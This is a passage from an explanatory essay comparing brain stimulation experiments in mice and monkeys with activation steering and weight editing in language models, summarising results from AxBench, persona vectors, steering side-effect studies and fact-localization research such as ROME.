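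Making stimulation detectable is far easier than using it to convey chosen content. A mouse that licks whenever it notices something shows only that it can tell stimulation from no stimulation. If every group of 40 neurons produced the same vague sensation, an experimenter could stimulate a hundred different groups and still send only one message. In the experiment by Dalgleish and colleagues, mice improved with practice by about the same amount whether the laser activated the same neurons each day or different ones. The exact cells therefore seemed to matter little for detection, which favors coarse stimulation, but the experiment did not test whether the mice could tell one group from another.

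Training may also explain why stimulating arbitrary neurons was enough in the mice, while Andrei and colleagues' monkeys benefited only from stimulation of well-matched ones. The mice had learned to detect the artificial activity itself, whereas the monkeys were trying to detect a picture. Cicmil and Krug note that monkeys seem to need special training before they can report stimulation in visual areas beyond V1.

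Conveying specific content to a mouse by stimulating its brain probably requires choosing individual cells. Neurons with different preferred orientations lie mixed together in mouse V1, so coarse stimulation of a patch would drive all of them. In 2019, Marshel and colleagues instead aimed light at individual neurons that preferred the same orientation. Mice that had learned to tell two striped patterns apart then responded as if they had seen the pattern with that orientation. In a monkey, neurons that prefer the same orientation lie together, so an electrode can favour one orientation. The two species may have equally redundant codes for orientation, but only the monkey's layout allows coarse stimulation to select one.

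Stimulating well-chosen cells can help or hinder perception. Russell, Fişek and colleagues (2024), in *The influence of cortical activity on perception depends on behavioral state*, stimulated about 20 neurons in mouse V1 that preferred the orientation of a pattern the mice were trying to detect. This helped the mice detect very faint patterns (2% contrast) but made them miss more of the clearer ones (10% contrast). With the clearer patterns, stimulation more strongly suppressed other neurons with the same preference. Stimulation reliably changed detection only when the mice were highly engaged, judged by their wide pupils and the low synchrony of their neurons. Someone using it to help a mouse detect a pattern would therefore first have to check the mouse's state and how visible the pattern already was.

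## Steering language models by adding directions to their activations

Researchers can change each unit's activation in an artificial network by an exact amount, which no implant can do to neurons. Language models therefore let them test premise 3, that a push shared by many units changes what those units carry, without the complications of spreading current and firing thresholds. Steering adds a direction to a model's activations while it runs, and this often changes what the model writes. But the units share the push only loosely, because the amount differs from unit to unit.

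### Building a direction and adding it

The simplest recipe subtracts one average from another. In the version that Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested, it has four steps.

1. Collect texts that have some property, such as a happy tone, and texts that lack it. Wu and colleagues used 72 of each.
2. Run the model on every text and record one layer's activations at each token.
3. Subtract the average for the texts without the property from the average for the texts with it, and rescale the result to a length of 1. This is the steering direction, w.
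4. While the model writes something new, replace the layer's activations, h, with h + αw at each token, where α sets the strength. The later layers continue from the altered state.

In the earlier example with two units, the difference between the happy and angry averages was (2, −2). Adding it to an angry text's state of (2, 5) gives (4, 3). This raises the probe A − B from −3 to 1, which is on the happy side of the cut-off. The operator doesn't need to know what A or B represents, but does need to raise A and lower B. A pulse that added 2 to both units would leave A − B at −3.

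GPT-2-XL, an early language model, has 1,600 units in each layer, so a steering direction for it is a list of 1,600 numbers, one for each unit. Steering doesn't require interpreting the units, but it still adjusts each one separately.

### From pairs of words to persona vectors

In 2022, Subramani and colleagues found directions that made a model produce a chosen sentence, but finding each direction required a separate search. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues introduced activation addition, which needs much less computation and can work from a single pair of prompts. They ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, multiplied the difference by a chosen strength, and added the result to the model's activations as it processed a new prompt. The model then continued "I hate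 you because" with a declaration of love instead of an insult.

Adding a direction for weddings at the best layer raised the share of GPT-2-XL's continuations that contained wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90%. Steering had a smaller effect in a test of several single-word topics at a fixed strength. It made the model discuss most of them 5 to 20 percentage points more often, but "art" was an exception.

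Later in 2023, Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced representation engineering, which used a wider range of methods to find directions. The same year, Li and colleagues steered models towards truthful answers by changing activations only in the attention heads where they differed between true and false statements.

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), their method automatically turns a plain-language description of a character trait into a direction, again by taking the difference between two averages. An operator can use the direction to monitor the trait, or subtract it to suppress the trait if further training has accidentally introduced it. Researchers later extracted ten such directions, one for each end of the "Big Five" personality scales, and combined them to control several traits at once.

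### Dropping units and pooling them

A steering direction can still work after many units are lost, but it works much less well after units are pooled. The cosine between two steering directions measures how closely they line up. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Suppose the desired push on four units is (3, −1, −2, 2). An operator who can reach only the first two units can deliver (3, −1, 0, 0), which has a cosine of 0.75 with the desired push. An operator who can reach all four, but must push the first two equally and the last two equally, does best with the average of each pair. The result is (1, 1, 0, 0), with a cosine of only 0.33, because the −2 and 2 in the second pair cancel.

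For a layer with many units and a direction with random entries, the cosine with the original direction depends only on how much of its squared length remains. Pushing a random half of the units keeps half of it, so the cosine is √(1/2), or about 0.71. If all the units in each block of 16 must be pushed by the same amount, that amount is the average of the block's 16 entries. The average of 16 independent entries has a sixteenth of the variance of one entry, so the cosine is √(1/16), or 0.25.

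The operator can turn up a poorly aligned push until it delivers the full wanted amount along the steering direction, but this also enlarges the part at right angles. By Pythagoras, the ratio of the unwanted part to the wanted part is

√(1/cosine² − 1)

| What the operator can do | Cosine | Unwanted push at full strength |
|---|---|---|
| Set every unit separately | 1 | None |
| Set a random half of the units | 0.71 | Equal to the wanted push |
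| Set a random sixteenth of the units | 0.25 | 3.9 times the wanted push |
| Set blocks of 16 units, one value each | 0.25 | 3.9 times the wanted push |

The last two rows match because both give the operator one adjustable value for every 16 units. Driving all the units is no advantage if the operator can't set the amount for each unit separately.

In a layer of 1,600 units, an unwanted push 3.9 times as large as the wanted one would spread over so many directions that it would typically move any other particular feature by only about a tenth of the wanted amount (3.9/√1,600 ≈ 0.1). But a model may store thousands of features in a layer, and the layer's overall state would move about four times as far as the operator intended.

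A probe can still tell happy texts from angry ones after the same pooling. Suppose the two kinds of text differ in each of the 1,600 units by about half a standard deviation of noise, with random signs and independent noise. The best probe then separates the two averages by 0.5 × √1,600 = 20 standard deviations and almost never errs. If an observer sees only the 100 block totals, a typical total differs by 2 single-unit standard deviations, since the 16 signs partly cancel, and has noise of 4. The difference is again half the noise, but with only 100 measurements, a retrained probe separates the averages by 0.5 × √100 = 5 standard deviations and is right about 99.4% of the time.

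Pooling reduces both the probe's separation and the cosine of the push to a quarter. The probe stays accurate because it had more separation than it needed, but the operator cannot keep the unwanted part of the push out of the network. With a weaker signal, such as a difference between the texts of a tenth of a standard deviation in each unit, pooling would lower the probe's accuracy from about 98% to 69%.

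These figures assume that the entries within a block are unrelated. If they have a correlation of ρ, the cosine for blocks of m units is

√([1 + (m − 1)ρ]/m)

With blocks of 16 and a ρ of 0.5, it rises to 0.73, and with a ρ of 1 pooling loses nothing. Nerve fibres beside one electrode of a cochlear implant come close to a ρ of 1, as do neighbouring neurons in a monkey's area MT. The order of units in a language model's layer is usually arbitrary, so blocks of neighbouring units have no such advantage.

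### Steering against prompting and finetuning

A developer can also prompt a model to write about weddings. Turner and colleagues hoped that steering would be more reliable than prompting, and one of their comparisons supported this. Prompting an OPT model from 2022 to be less toxic raised its toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.200, while steering lowered it to 0.112. But OPT had not been trained to follow instructions, so this was a weak test of prompting.

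Wu and colleagues made a broader comparison on two Gemma-2 models that do follow instructions. For each of 500 concepts, they had the models respond to ten ordinary requests while each method tried to bring the concept into the answer. Another language model gave every response 0, 1 or 2 points for expressing the concept (C), for relevance to the request (I) and for fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

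3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

or zero if any of the three is zero. A response with scores of 2, 1 and 2 gets 1.5, while one that expresses the concept perfectly in gibberish gets nothing. Wu and colleagues chose each method's strength on half of the requests and tested it on the other half. They also measured how well the methods could detect a concept in a text, using the AUC.

| Method | Detecting the concept (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
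|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trained changes to activations in several layers) | Not tested | 0.741 |
| Finetuning all weights (smaller model only) | Not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained both to detect and to steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe's direction | 0.940 | 0.098 |

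The last row is direct evidence against inferring premise 3 from premise 2. The linear probe detected concepts as well as the difference in means did, but steered less than half as well. Choosing SAE features by how well they detected a concept raised the AUC to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score, to 0.157. Persona vectors may therefore be more dependable for monitoring a trait than for changing it, although Wu and colleagues tested concepts, not personality traits.

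Prompting's score rose from about 0.7 on the model with two billion parameters to nearly 1.1 on the one with nine billion, while ReFT-r1's did not improve.

The poor result for SAEs is partly a labelling problem. Wu and colleagues took their concepts from automatic descriptions of SAE features, and acknowledge that such descriptions tend to be shallow. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, instead labelled features by matching them to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". The features they selected steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but less well than prompting. However, the published LoRA score they used was for the original concepts. Prompting also did better with the new labels, so the new concepts may have been easier.

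Jørgensen and Hansen consider the comparison with prompting somewhat unfair, because developers train these models to respond to prompts. They describe steering with SAE features as controlled damage, more useful for research than for products. A prompt also changes the activations, but through the model's own calculations, so the resulting states are probably closer to those that occurred in training. Premise 3 requires only that steering change the model's behaviour, which the better methods do, even if prompting works better.

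### Side effects

By 2026, the best steering methods had overtaken prompting on AxBench. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, asked whether these methods would still beat prompting after accounting for side effects. They tested 23 methods, including prompting and finetuning, on the same two Gemma models. For each method with an adjustable strength, they compared the gain in the concept score with the average loss on eleven other measures, such as fluency, general knowledge, mathematics and social bias.

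No method that steers activations had a stronger effect than prompting without larger side effects. One of the strongest, A-PSR, acts on every layer and adjusts its strength from token to token. It raised the concept score, out of a possible 2, by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, while the other measures worsened by an average of 0.11 and 0.12 of their ranges, respectively. Stronger steering generally did more damage. Wu and colleagues had likewise found that responses became steadily less relevant to the request as they increased the strength of any of the steering methods.

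The next table shows results for the smaller model, at one strength per method. Each cell gives the score for English requests, then the average for Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. All scores range from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| LoRA | 1.08 / 1.12 | 0.30 / 0.47 | 0.03 / 0.06 |
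| A-PSR | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 / 0.67 | 0.32 / 0.56 | 0.21 / 0.40 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |

Adding the difference-in-means direction had the same intended effect in other languages as in English, but more than twice the side effects. Testing only whether the concept appeared would not reveal the additional side effects.

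Some weak pushes improved abilities they were not meant to affect, and reversing the push removed or reversed the improvement. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that concepts overlap, so changing one also changes others, as one would expect from superposition. If so, better-chosen directions could reduce side effects but perhaps not eliminate them.

The ranking depends on giving the eleven measures equal weight, and a developer who cared only about fluency might rank the methods differently. Both models date from 2024 and are small by current standards. An operator can also set the strength of steering to any value, which isn't possible with a prompt, and these scores don't measure that practical advantage.

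### Uneven effects across inputs

Steering can have the opposite of its intended effect on some inputs even when the average effect is a gain. If seven answers each move two points in the wanted direction and three each move one point the other way, the average is still a gain of 1.1 points. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls such inputs "anti-steerable" and measures how common they are across 36 sets of questions about a model's traits and opinions.

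Part of the cause may lie in the texts used to compute the direction. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that, across several families of models, steering works better when the activations for the two groups of texts are clearly separated. If the groups' average activations are 4 apart but activations within each group differ from one another by 8, the difference between the averages describes few individual texts well. Developers can use this separation to spot unpromising directions before using them, but it is only correlated with success, so a well-separated direction may still fail on some inputs.

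### Several directions for one behaviour

A direction that works need not be the one the model itself uses, because adding an output-null direction to it doesn't change its effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, express this with the matrix J, which gives the change in each possible next word's score for a small change in each unit. If Jv₀ = 0 for some direction v₀, then

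J(v + v₀) = Jv

and no test of the output can distinguish v from v + v₀. J changes from one text to another, however, so a direction has no effect in general only if it is output-null for all of them.

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on two models with five traits, including politeness, sentiment and truthfulness. They changed each steering vector by adding random directions perpendicular to it. This changed the vector's effect on the model's text by an average of 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, which is negligible by convention. They also compared each difference in means with the direction along which activations varied most. The cosines between the two directions ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet their effects differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations.

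The evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because the random additions had a length of 1. If the steering vector had a length of 5, adding them would hardly change its direction (the cosine would be 0.98). Two vectors can also have similar effects because neither has much effect, which would be the simplest explanation for a pair that points in nearly opposite directions. In AxBench, where a method had to produce a visible change to score, a direction of greatest variation scored 0.105, less than half the score of the difference in means.

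Mathematically, adding any of many different directions can still produce the same output. This helps someone who only wants control, but it means that successful steering is poor evidence about how the model represents politeness or truth.

### Choosing units within a layer

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* that singling out particular units brings a substantial benefit, which would not be expected if steering could ignore what units do. They had a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters answer yes-or-no questions, and steered the 128 units of a single attention head either together or one at a time.

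| Units steered | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 70.52% |
| Whole head, older method | 71.56% |
| Whole head and other parts, newer method | 73.70% |
| One unit of the head | 74.53% |

Steering some single units improved the answers, steering others made them worse, and steering others had no effect. Steering four helpful units together improved the answers more, and adding two harmful units reduced the gain. Feng and colleagues built a method on this result. It compares each unit's activation on matched good and bad answers, counts how often one is higher than the other, and steers at most 100 of the units with the most consistent differences.

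Their best single unit was picked from 32 after testing every fourth unit in the head, and a result picked this way tends to look better than it is. On a question whose answer was "yes", steering that unit made "yes" more likely and "no" less likely. A push towards "yes" could raise accuracy just by offsetting a tendency to answer "no" too often, without making the model better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The method also did poorly on a different task, Yang and colleagues' multilingual test of the smaller Gemma model, where its overall gain in English was below their 0.1-point threshold for inclusion. Selecting units can evidently help with some tasks, but it hasn't replaced directions that cover a whole layer.

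### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

Developers can also change a model permanently by editing its weights, for example to correct a fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether finding where a model stores a fact shows where to edit it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, had recalled correctly.

The researchers located each fact by causal tracing. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model assigned "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the words "The Space Needle" reduced that to 0.001. They then restored the original activations in a few neighbouring layers, leaving the noise in the input. The more the probability recovers, the more information about the fact those layers' activations carry.

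Next, they used a method called ROME to edit the weights of one layer so that the model gave a chosen false answer, and repeated this at different layers. If the location of a fact mattered for editing, edits should have worked best where tracing had found the fact. At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, the correlation between edit success and the tracing results was −0.13. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success across all edits, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

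One reason is that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. The choice of layer explained much less of the variation in success in these tests, yet tracing still added at most about three percentage points to the variation explained. It helped most when the edit had to make the model give the right answer to a noisy input, as in tracing itself.

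Their tentative explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Information accumulates from layer to layer, so a change in one place can override what other layers contribute. This helps coarse control in one respect, because an editor doesn't need to find the exact site. It also shows that knowing where a network carries information may not reveal where to change it. Conversely, *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) concludes that a successful edit is little evidence that the behaviour resides where the edit was made. In one case, carefully optimised changes at random locations worked as well as retraining the whole model.

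Other researchers reply that causal tracing was the wrong way to choose where to edit. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes the components that look up a fact from those that later turn it into an answer. Edits to the later components often failed when a question was asked in a different form, because the model could retrieve the fact by another route, much as backup heads take over in GPT-2-small. Edits to the lookup components were more robust, including when the model was retrained to try to restore the fact.

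*Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) selects individual neurons to edit for each fact. Its method was better than earlier methods that locate a fact before editing it, both at changing the fact and at leaving others unchanged, though it made the model's text somewhat less fluent. Edits guided by causal tracing often altered similar but unrelated facts. Hase and colleagues had also tested reworded questions and neighbouring facts, and tracing didn't help there either, so the improvement probably comes from a better way of locating facts and not just from a stricter test.
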